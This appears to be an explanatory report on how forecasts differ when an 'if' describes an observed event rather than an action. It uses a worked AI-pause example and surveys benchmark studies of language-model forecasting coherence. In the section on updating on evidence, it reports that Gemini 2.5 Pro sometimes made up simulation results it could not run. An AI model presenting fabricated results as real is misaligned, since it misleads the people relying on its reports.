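# Do language models confuse conditional and unconditional forecasts?

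## What is the difference between predicting an outcome, predicting it given an event, and predicting it given an action?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a future event is. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now produce these forecasts on almost any question a user types in, and some users act on them. Many of these questions contain an "if". For example, a legislative aide might ask a model how likely an AI-caused disaster is if Congress pauses the training of the most powerful AI systems. The aide could be asking how likely a disaster would be if we learned that a pause had happened, or how a pause would change the likelihood of a disaster. These two questions have different answers, and sometimes one answer is that the risk goes up while the other is that it goes down.

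### Definitions

Let Y be the outcome, here a disaster, and X the event in the "if" clause, here a pause. An *unconditional forecast* is P(Y), the probability of the outcome averaged over everything that might happen first, including what people decide to do. Someone who puts P(disaster) at 8% has already accounted for the chance that Congress will pass a pause and for any effect the pause would have.

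A *conditional forecast* is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. It is the probability of Y in the worlds where we observe X, whatever made X happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, P(Y | X) = P(Y and X) / P(X). The numerator is the *joint probability*, the chance that both X and Y happen, which is easy to mistake for the conditional probability but is usually much smaller.

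An *interventional forecast* is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone brings X about in the present world. The do-operator, a notation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks that someone has set X from outside rather than observed it. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's (2016) textbook on causal inference, describes conditioning as narrowing one's focus to the cases where X holds. Conditioning changes only our view of the world, whereas an intervention changes the world itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter, so a cook who sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on. A cook who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match also gets a flame, but learns nothing about the gas, because the flame no longer depends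 on its usual causes.

The forecasting company FutureSearch sells separate tools for conditional forecasts and forecasts for decisions. Its documentation page *Decision* explains that a conditional forecast answers "in worlds where X happens, what else is true?" and a forecast for a decision answers "what does choosing X actually cause?"

Predicting an outcome given an event differs from predicting it given an action mainly because of *confounders*. A confounder is a common cause of the condition and the outcome, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather. It is reasonable to expect more crime on a day when ice cream sales are high, but closing every ice cream shop in the city would not change the amount of crime.

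Forecasters also use *counterfactual*, often loosely, for any "what if", but strictly it means a claim about what would have happened in a particular past case had one thing been different. Pearl sorts these questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels seeing, doing and imagining. What a survey tells us about an election result is a question of seeing, whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question of doing, and whether the aspirin stopped my headache is a question of imagining, since it requires a comparison with a past that did not occur. Answers at a higher level settle questions at the lower ones, but not the other way round. A shop owner cannot tell from sales records alone what would happen if she doubled the price, because customers may respond in ways they never did before. Unconditional and conditional forecasts both belong to seeing, while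 interventional forecasts belong to doing.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.05 probability of a shock early next year, such as a near miss that reveals AI systems to be more dangerous than people had believed. Legislators pause AI training with probability 0.3 if the shock occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't. The shock and the pause can each happen or not, which gives four possible worlds, and the probability of a disaster later in the year depends on both.

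| World | Probability of this world | Probability of disaster in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.0075 |
| Shock, no pause | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 | 0.6 | 0.0210 |
| No shock, pause | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| No shock, no pause | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 0.05 | 0.0470 |

The example stipulates the true effect of the pause in the third column. The pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock, from 0.6 to 0.5 after a shock and from 0.05 to 0.03 without one.

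The unconditional forecast, P(disaster), is the sum of the last column, about 0.076. The joint probability of a disaster and a pause is the sum of the two pause rows, 0.0075 + 0.0003, or about 0.008.

The conditional forecast is that joint probability divided by the probability of a pause, which is 0.015 + 0.0095 = 0.0245, so P(disaster | pause) ≈ 0.32. The same calculation for the worlds without a pause gives 0.068 / 0.9755 ≈ 0.07. Disaster is more than four times as likely in worlds with a pause as in worlds without one, although the pause never makes a disaster more likely. The difference arises because a pause is evidence of a shock, and disaster is more likely in worlds with a shock. Legislators in this example hardly ever act unless something has frightened them, so 61% of the worlds with a pause have had a shock (0.015 out of 0.0245), compared with under 4% of the worlds without a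 pause.

Now suppose that somebody imposes the pause regardless of whether a shock has come. The shock keeps the probability it has at present, 0.05, because a vote in a legislature does not reach back and produce a near miss. Then

P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.054

P(disaster | do(no pause)) = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.078

Pausing cuts the risk by nearly a third, even though learning that a pause has happened should raise our estimate of the risk sharply. Both pairs of numbers are correct and come from the same table.

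FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gave a forecast with the same pattern about a real pause. Human forecasters produce this pattern too. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight discusses a market in which people bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. These prices fit two explanations. The more natural one, which dynomight thinks is probably right, is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. The other is that the no-fly zone itself would have no effect, but declaring it would reveal that NATO's leaders are aggressive and will go on to send tanks. The prices alone don't show which explanation the bettors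 had in mind.

These numbers are not enough to answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a year had a shock, no pause and then a disaster. Would a pause have prevented the disaster? After a shock, the risk is 0.6 without a pause and 0.5 with one. If pauses never cause disasters, a pause would have prevented one in six of the disasters in such years (0.1 out of 0.6). But if pauses prevent some disasters and cause others, the same two risks are compatible with a pause preventing as many as five in six. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how a pause works in the individual case, which even a perfectly accurate table of risks doesn't show.

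### The adjustment formula

The step from the table to the interventional forecast has a general form, the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Z is the confounder and the sum runs over its possible values z. The formula averages the probability of the outcome under the action across the states of the confounder, weighting each state by its present probability. The conditional forecast is the same sum, but weighted by P(Z = z | X = x), the probabilities of the confounder after learning that X happened. In the example, the whole gap between 0.32 and 0.054 comes from weighting the shock at 0.61 in the conditional forecast and at 0.05 in the forecast given the action.

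Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the formula from two things that an intervention does not change. The first is the process that produces the confounder, so P(Z) stays the same. The second is how the outcome responds to the action and the confounder together, so a pause after a shock carries the same risk whether it happened in the usual way or somebody forced it. The intervention removes only the influence of Z on X. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means deleting the arrows that point into X.

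They apply it to a drug trial in which patients chose whether to take the drug. Among men, 93% of those who took it recovered, against 87% of those who did not. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. But women recovered less often with or without the drug and made up most of those who took it, so in the pooled data only about 78% of takers recovered, against about 83% of the rest. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all patients reverses the result. By that calculation, 83% would recover if everyone took the drug and 78% if nobody did, so a doctor who relied on the pooled figures would withhold an effective drug.

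The formula is valid only if Z meets what Pearl and coauthors call the backdoor criterion. Among other things, Z must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, which roughly means that no confounding remains once we hold Z fixed. In the invented example, the shock is the only confounder by assumption. A real pause would have many, including public opinion, election outcomes and what intelligence agencies know. Some would be things the decision makers privately know or believe. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 2013, in a passage that dynomight quotes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, that when decision makers know things that bettors do not, the decision is a sign of that hidden information, so market estimates reflect the information as well as the effect of the decision.

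Second, Z must not include anything that X affects, even if holding more things fixed seems more careful. A pause is supposed to work by changing the number of large training runs, so a forecaster who compared worlds with and without a pause while holding fixed the number of runs after the vote would leave out that effect. The textbook's example is a drug that acts by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients who have equal blood pressure after treatment leaves out part of the drug's effect.

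Predicting an outcome given an action also assumes, less obviously, that the intervention has no side effects beyond setting X. Pearl and coauthors observe that assigning a patient a drug may work differently from forcing it on someone with religious objections. Similarly, a pause that companies agree to among themselves may have different effects from one that a court imposes, so "do(pause)" doesn't fully specify the question. FutureSearch therefore makes explicit its users' assumptions about whether the decision is public, when it happens, and how everyone else reacts. By default, its tool assumes that the decision comes soon and counts other people's reactions among the consequences.

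Even when all the conditions hold, the formula only shows which numbers a forecaster needs. If nobody has tried a pause, there are no records from which to estimate the risk of disaster under a pause with and without a shock, so the forecaster has to rely on judgment.

Sometimes none of this is necessary, because P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that plan by predicting the results of their own actions, states the condition: the agent takes into account its own action and the full state of the world, and nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome. A legislator who already knows that no shock has occurred is in this position in the example. For that legislator the risk is 0.03 with a pause and 0.05 without, and it makes no difference whether one sees the pause or does it. Randomisation achieves the same thing by force. If a coin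 flip decided on the pause, pauses would be no more common after shocks than at other times, and observing one would carry no news about the shock. This is why dynomight proposes that people who consult prediction markets about a decision should commit to rolling a 20-sided die, and let a coin decide whenever one particular number comes up. Bets would count only in those cases. (He adds that he hopes NATO will not settle the no-fly zone that way.)

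### Does a decision really need the interventional forecast?

Most people who work on causal inference take it for granted that decisions should use P(Y | do(X)), the probability of the outcome given the action, but some philosophers disagree. Under *evidential decision theory*, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so decisions should use P(Y | X). Under *causal decision theory*, one should choose by what the act would bring about. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) compares the two theories in a hypothetical American election. The winner makes no difference to the risk of a nuclear attack, but the risk is 1/3 in the worlds where Hillary Clinton wins and 1/4 in the worlds where Jeb Bush does. A causal decision theorist is therefore indifferent between the candidates, while an evidential decision theorist votes for Bush. The post concludes that evidential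 decision theory is wrong.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that conditional markets give decision makers the wrong quantity. Hanson has not accepted that prediction markets fail for this reason. Replying in the comments, he declined to say which conditional a decision requires and said only that the traders and the decision maker should use the same one.

The dispute makes little difference to ordinary advice. A legislator weighing a pause usually knows whether there has been a shock and knows the reasons for his or her own vote, and so learns little about the shock from voting yes. The figure of 0.32 applies to an outsider who knows only that a pause has passed, and it would be odd for the legislator, who knows more, to use it. So on either theory, at least approximately, the figures that matter for the vote are the ones that compare a pause with no pause in the legislator's actual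 circumstances.

### Scoring

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. On average, forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

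But a score can only reward the right answer to the question that the outcomes resolve. Suppose a tournament asks "If there is a pause, will there be a disaster?" and, as is normal, the organisers wait to see whether a pause happens and cancel the question if it does not. In the invented world, they would cancel it almost 98% of the time. In the remaining cases the disaster rate is 0.32, so a forecaster who says 0.32 can expect a Brier score of about 0.22, and one who says 0.076 can expect about 0.28. A forecaster who gives the correct interventional forecast, 0.054, can expect about 0.29, the worst score of the three, even though the legislative aide may have needed that number.

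The organisers also cannot score the interventional question instead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) sorts forecasts into the same three kinds, unconditional, conditional and interventional, and notes that real-world tests usually cannot resolve the interventional kind because only one history happens.

### The possible errors

Suppose the aide asks for the risk with and without a pause to learn what a pause would do. The table shows what the aide would conclude from a correct answer and from three mistaken ones.

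| What the forecaster gives | Risk with a pause | Risk without | Apparent effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional forecasts (correct) | 0.054 | 0.078 | Cuts the risk by nearly a third |
| Unconditional forecast, twice | 0.076 | 0.076 | None |
| Joint probabilities | 0.008 | 0.068 | Removes almost all the risk |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.32 | 0.07 | More than quadruples the risk |

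A forecaster *ignores the condition* when it is asked for P(Y | X) or P(Y | do(X)) and gives P(Y), or a number close to it, instead. Equal answers to the conditional and unconditional questions don't prove that this happened, because some conditions have no bearing on the outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to treat nearly identical branches as a real finding. Showing that a forecaster ignored the condition requires a case where the condition is known to matter.

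*Giving the joint probability* is a mistake in arithmetic or reading. It makes the pause look very good only because pauses are rare, so the probability of a pause occurring together with any other event is low. In this example, it happens to get the direction right.

*Reading an action as evidence* means giving P(Y | X) when the person asking needs P(Y | do(X)). It is the hardest of these errors to catch from the numbers, because they are *coherent*: they agree with the laws of probability, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong. For example, weighting 0.32 and 0.07 by the chances of a pause and no pause gives the unconditional probability, 0.076.

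The reverse error, *reading evidence as an action*, is to give P(Y | do(X)) to someone who wants to know what an observation implies. An insurer abroad whose only news is that the United States has paused AI training should put the risk of disaster at 0.32. A forecaster who answered 0.054, because pauses make disasters less likely, would lead the insurer to charge about a sixth of what it should.

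Taken literally, the question of whether language models confuse conditional and unconditional forecasts is about whether they ignore the condition. For advice, it matters at least as much whether they treat actions as evidence, and a model can improve on one of these errors while getting worse on the other. A model that ignores the condition and tells the aide 0.076 is off by about 0.02 from the risk under an imposed pause. A model that conditions correctly on seeing a pause and answers 0.32 is off by more than ten times as much, and wrongly implies that imposing a pause raises the risk.

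## Do models' forecasts change correctly when a condition is added?

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark in which forecasters give probabilities for future events, such as a human setting foot on Mars by 2030. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

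FRI, the institute that runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Live contests have produced similar results, though. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Chance could easily explain that difference. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

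These results mostly concern P(Y). A forecaster could match superforecasters on such questions and still go wrong when someone adds an "if".

### Accuracy on conditional questions

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, thought it looked like "some kind of weird misunderstanding" of the concept. FRI does not appear to have published the test, and Alexander gives no numbers. He also doesn't say which models FRI tested or what they got wrong. They might have ignored the condition, given the joint probability, or moved their forecasts in the right direction by the wrong amount.

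Models still did well on ordinary questions. In October 2025, around the time of the test, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

Poor scores on conditional questions can have causes other than confusion. Models sometimes copy market prices, which few conditional questions have. ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current market price for some questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994. Conditional questions can also be harder. In the invented world of the previous section, a perfect forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.07 when predicting whether there will be a disaster, but about 0.22 when predicting whether there will be a disaster if there is a pause, because the outcome is much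 less certain in worlds with a pause. A fair test would therefore compare models with people, or with the best achievable score, on the same conditional questions. Alexander does not say whether FRI did this.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch was more optimistic in June 2026, and thought that AI forecasters were less confused than people about what a condition implies. He also believed that nobody had ever scored conditional forecasts for accuracy, so he evidently didn't know about FRI's test.

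Schwarz based this on 33 linked conditional and unconditional forecasts about a US government order of 12 June that forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable. The reason for the order was unclear. Schwarz listed four possible explanations, including political leverage over the company and fear of what the model could do, and had FutureSearch's forecasting system work out what would follow from each. One question was whether, if the motive was political leverage, Anthropic would try to bring the model back quickly for Americans by checking customers' identities. FutureSearch also lists forecasts of when Fable would return under three assumed causes, next to an unconditional forecast.

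Schwarz read the written rationales and judged that the system was reasoning from four different worlds. A superforecaster he consulted agreed that the conditional forecasts looked very good. But neither scored the forecasts, and Schwarz, who helps build the system, said he did not know whether they were accurate. A rationale can also describe the condition faithfully even when the forecast hardly changes.

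The Fable questions were easier than most in one respect, because their condition was a fact about the past that the forecaster did not know: why the government had acted. When the condition is a future decision, the forecaster also has to work out what else must be true if people make that decision. Schwarz thought this was a much more serious problem, and advised conditioning only on the present or on decisions the user can make now.

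FRI's result and Schwarz's impression could both be right, since they concern different systems, months apart, and probably different kinds of condition. If FRI scored its forecasts against outcomes, its test deserves more weight than an impression from reading rationales, but it is hard to say how much more without the details.

People already use models' conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by leading models, includes estimates of how catastrophic risks change if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. FRI presents these as a way to study how capabilities and policy interventions affect the risk. But worlds where AI advances quickly may also differ in other ways that affect the risk, so these forecasts don't isolate the effect of faster progress.

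### Checking forecasts without outcomes

Scoring conditional forecasts is slow, because most conditions never come true. A quicker method is to ask a forecaster several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. The definition of conditional probability rearranges to

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

so one can ask for all three numbers separately and compare the two sides. Let A be the pause on AI training and B the disaster from the invented example. A coherent forecaster who gives 0.0245 for a pause and 0.32 for a disaster given a pause must give about 0.008 for both happening. A forecaster who ignores the condition, and so answers 0.076 where it should answer 0.32, is committed to about 0.002. If it nevertheless answers 0.008 when asked about both events together, it has contradicted itself.

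The rule extends to chains of events:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = P(A and B and C)

For a shock, then a pause, then a disaster, this gives 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075, as in the first row of the table in the previous section.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models of that time against both rules and eight others. They combined questions from prediction platforms and news articles into logically related sets, and put each question to the model separately. To measure how inconsistent a set of answers was, they treated the probabilities as betting odds and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee whatever happened. They counted a set as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

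OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, failed often:

| Check | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 41% | 66% |
| Chained rule | 30% | 54% |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |

The model contradicted itself about as often on an event and its opposite (last row), where no condition is involved, as it did in the first two rows. So the figures show that the model gave inconsistent answers to all sorts of related questions, not that it has a special weakness with conditions.

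Violations of the conditional rule were unusually informative about accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, larger violations went with worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule relating an event to its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. But they tested few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models are generally both more consistent and more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that later researchers reduced violations on this benchmark by training models on forecasting outcomes, even though the training did not target consistency.

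### Do newer models contradict themselves?

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities, mostly when each question comes in a separate conversation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.) One model gave 0.40 and 0.38 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.82, rather than 0.78, for the two combined. A bettor could exploit such answers to guarantee an average profit of between 0.002 and 0.199 per unit staked, depending on the model.

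GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models, but even its coherence depended on the prompt. Its contradictions grew when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and they almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast with questions from ForecastBench. It tested three rules on 30 sets of related questions: the probabilities of exhaustive and mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to 1, a broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one it contains, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the three models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions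 were asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. The models could evidently apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but had no stable set of probabilities that carried over from one chat to the next.

Web search does not cure this. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could retrieve news, and asked it about ForecastBench events and, separately, their opposites. The mean squared error in the sum was 0.047, which means that the two probabilities typically missed a total of 1 by about 0.2. (A second model that they trained to reconcile the answers removed most of this.)

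None of the three studies tested whether conditional and unconditional forecasts are consistent. Andrews and Sarkar came closest in a side experiment on returns two, five and ten years ahead, given that the stock was still listed by then. But every question included this condition, so the experiment could only detect contradictions among the conditional forecasts.

The studies still matter to someone who wants to know what a condition changes. Suppose the legislative aide asks a model about the risk of disaster with a pause in one chat and without a pause in another. The true effect of a pause in the invented example is about 0.02, so if the model's answers vary between chats by even a fraction of what Yuan and colleagues measured, most of the difference the aide sees will be noise. FutureSearch says it forecasts both branches together for this reason.

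### Conditioning when the prompt supplies the evidence

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) is the most direct recent test of conditional answers. Seven models read short invented records and answered questions about them in separate conversations. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and its past reports give some evidence of which. Potash asked how likely the plant was to close and how likely it was that one of the sources, the *Vigoum Gazette*, was careful. Potash also asked how likely the plant was to close if a reliable check showed that the *Gazette* was careful, and how likely if the check showed that it was careless.

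The *Gazette* says that the plant will stay open, so learning that it is careful should make closure less likely. The right answers are 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, and the chance that it is careful is 0.258. The conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of their conditions, must average out to the unconditional forecast:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This is the *law of total probability*. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to satisfying it: their direct answers differed from the weighted average of their own conditional answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 was more than four times as incoherent as GPT-6.1 Sol on Potash's scale.

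Some of this incoherence comes from sensitivity to wording and would shrink if several answers were averaged. To isolate this effect, Potash worded some questions in three ways. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro still showed substantial contradictions that rewording did not explain. More reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

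Every item has an exact right answer, so the answers can also be checked for accuracy. The conditional answers were slightly more accurate than the unconditional ones. Potash measured errors in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%. When the records stated every probability, the average error across models was 0.07 for conditional answers and 0.09 for unconditional ones. These errors rose to 0.63 and 0.69 when the records used words such as "usually".

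This is partly because the condition settles one of the unknowns, which makes the calculation easier. Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence against the idea that current models don't understand what a condition is. Potash chose items in which the condition changed the answer by at least 0.10, so a model that ignored it would have had an error considerably larger than 0.07.

Filbry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing how models update on evidence, which is a form of conditioning where the evidence is the condition. They invented protein families, told models how likely each family was to produce each experimental result, and asked which family a protein belonged to as the results came in. Models that had to answer without reasoning first gave probabilities far from the correct ones after a few experiments. When allowed to reason, recent models got the probabilities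 almost exactly right, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

A harder version could not be solved exactly by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and sometimes made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal answer.

So recent models can usually condition correctly when the prompt includes the evidence and how strongly it bears on the outcome. A question about a pause on AI training includes neither, so the forecaster has to judge what sort of world would produce a pause and how dangerous that world would be. A model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still make these judgments poorly, which could plausibly explain the weakness that FRI reportedly found.

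### What coherent answers can hide

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, so no bettor can use them to guarantee a profit.

A forecaster can ignore every condition and still pass the consistency checks. Suppose it treats all events as unrelated. It gives 0.076 for a disaster, 0.076 for a disaster given a pause, and 0.0245 × 0.076 ≈ 0.002 for a pause and a disaster together. These answers satisfy both the conditional rule and the law of total probability exactly. The rules can only detect ignored conditions when the forecaster ignores the condition in one answer and takes it into account in another.

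Rare conditions make even that kind of contradiction hard to detect. A forecaster might give the right probability for a pause (0.0245) and for a pause together with a disaster (0.008), but say 0.076 instead of 0.32 for a disaster given a pause. That conditional forecast is too low by a factor of four. But the guaranteed profit from betting against these forecasts is only about 0.002, and Paleka and colleagues count a failure only from 0.01 upwards. The profit is small because the bet on the conditional forecast is cancelled if there is no pause, which happens nearly 98% of the time. Many of the events that policymakers ask about are similarly rare.

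These checks also don't show whether a forecaster has treated a condition as evidence or as an action. Conditional forecasts given in answer to interventional questions pass because they are coherent, as the previous section showed. The opposite mistake is nearly as hard to detect with the law of total probability. If a forecaster answers conditional questions with the interventional probabilities, 0.054 and 0.078, their weighted average is 0.077, which is close to the true unconditional probability of 0.076.

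Checking interventional answers for consistency requires a different rule, the adjustment formula, and a question that states what the confounders are. Potash included five such items, and the models' answers nearly always matched what the formula gave from their other answers. But in one item, technicians had chosen which batteries to charge slowly and which to charge fast, rather than assigning them at random, and two models made mistakes. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735 as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, and 0.6735 was the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275. Both models had given the right value for every component of the adjustment when asked for it separately, but they still treated an intervention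 on charging speed as evidence about the battery.

Changing one thing in a world and seeing what happens is a stronger test than coherence. Lee and colleagues can do this with a computer game by altering a save and playing on from both the original and the altered version.

### Are people any better?

People make many of the same mistakes. The best known is the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging that two events, A and B, are more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all. This breaks the conditional rule, because P(B | A) would have to be greater than 1.

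People also confuse a conditional probability, P(B | A), with its inverse, P(A | B). In a classic problem, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. Many people, including doctors, answer 95%. In the invented example, someone making the same mistake would answer 0.10, the probability of a pause given a disaster, instead of 0.32, the probability of a disaster given a pause.

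People also interpret conditional statements in different ways. When psychologists ask how probable it is that "if A, then B" is true, many people answer with something like P(B | A), but a sizeable minority give the probability that A and B both happen. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) note that how acceptable people find such a statement depends on both the conditional probability and whether A meaningfully supports B. "If it rains in Lisbon, the sun will rise tomorrow" sounds wrong, though the conditional probability is practically 1. So a person who hesitates over a conditional forecast may be doubting the connection between the events, which P(B | A) does not measure.

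Models don't simply reproduce these human errors. Potash found that Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended slightly to overestimate conjunctions relative to their parts, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to underestimate them.

There is still no direct comparison of people's and models' conditional forecasts. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe 500 pairs of questions for which the organisers asked models how likely each combination of outcomes was. Dividing the probability of a combination by the probability of one of its outcomes gives a conditional forecast. But the organisers did not ask people about the pairs. They calculated the human answers by treating the two events in each pair as independent, which amounts to assuming that people ignore the condition. They acknowledged that this put people at a disadvantage.

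The forecasting experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. They expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get smarter, rather than through a sudden leap in understanding. They are working on a benchmark that should provide a better measure within a few months.

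## When the condition is a decision, how does a model read the question?

Decisions are hard to use as conditions because people rarely make them at random. Anyone forecasting what follows "if Congress passes a pause" has to choose between a conditional forecast, which takes into account the events that would have led Congress to pass it, and an interventional forecast, which doesn't. Everyday English often doesn't make clear which one the person wants.

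### Claude Opus 5 on a pause

FutureSearch published the clearest example in 2026. It imagined a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training frontier AI models. It asked Claude Opus 5 how likely an event caused mainly by AI and doing more than $1 billion of damage would be if a US legislative pause passed before the end of 2026, and how likely if none did. The model answered about 62% with a pause and about 8% without one. A policymaker who took these numbers as the effect of a pause would conclude that it makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

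The model's written reasoning contradicts this interpretation. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, because the administration and a Republican Congress would have to reverse course within weeks. It described a world where they do so as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". Such a shock would also make a disaster likely, so the 62% mostly reflects what the world looks like after a shock, as in the invented example in the first section.

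The three figures imply an unconditional forecast:

0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08 ≈ 0.088

A model would have answered about 9% both times if it had ignored the condition, and less than 1% if it had given the joint probability of a pause and a disaster. Claude Opus 5's answers fit neither pattern, so in this case it did not confuse a conditional probability with an unconditional or joint one.

The figures imply that Congress would pass a pause in about 11% of the worlds with a disaster and 0.6% of the rest, which makes 62% seem a defensible guess. It will almost certainly never be tested, because a question like this is void unless Congress acts. Some of the 62% may also come from worlds where the disaster happens first, since a billion-dollar accident is the sort of shock that would lead Congress to act. The short deadline probably raises the number too. Given five years, Congress could pass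 a pause through ordinary politics, so a pause would be weaker evidence of an emergency.

So as far as anyone can tell, the model answered the question correctly, because it was asked for P(B | A) and gave it. FutureSearch agrees that the problem is the question, not the forecaster.

It is harder to say whether the model failed the policymaker, who needed to know the risk if someone imposed a pause. If a pause had no effect, that risk would equal the unconditional one, about 9%, and if a pause helped, it would be lower. An answer of 62% is therefore about seven times too high for this purpose, unless pauses cause disasters, which the model did not suggest. FutureSearch calls the forecast "worse than useless" to a decision maker, who may not notice what the number measures.

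How much the model is at fault depends on its prompt, which FutureSearch does not quote in full. If the prompt only requested P(B | A) and P(B | not A), it gave little indication that anyone was making a decision. If it said that the forecasts were for a policymaker, the model should have given the interventional numbers, or at least put a warning next to the conditional ones. The written reasoning is a partial defence, because it shows that the model did not treat the pause as the cause. But people often copy forecasts into a table without the reasoning.

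This is a single example, and FutureSearch, which sells forecasts for decisions, chose it to show why customers need them. FutureSearch admits in the post that its own product does not solve this case either. It expects its method to work when a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. Congress does not meet the first requirement because it is not a single person. When a committee decides, a forecaster soon starts thinking about what would persuade its members, and therefore about the shock.

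### "If X happens", "if we do X" and "if we were to do X"

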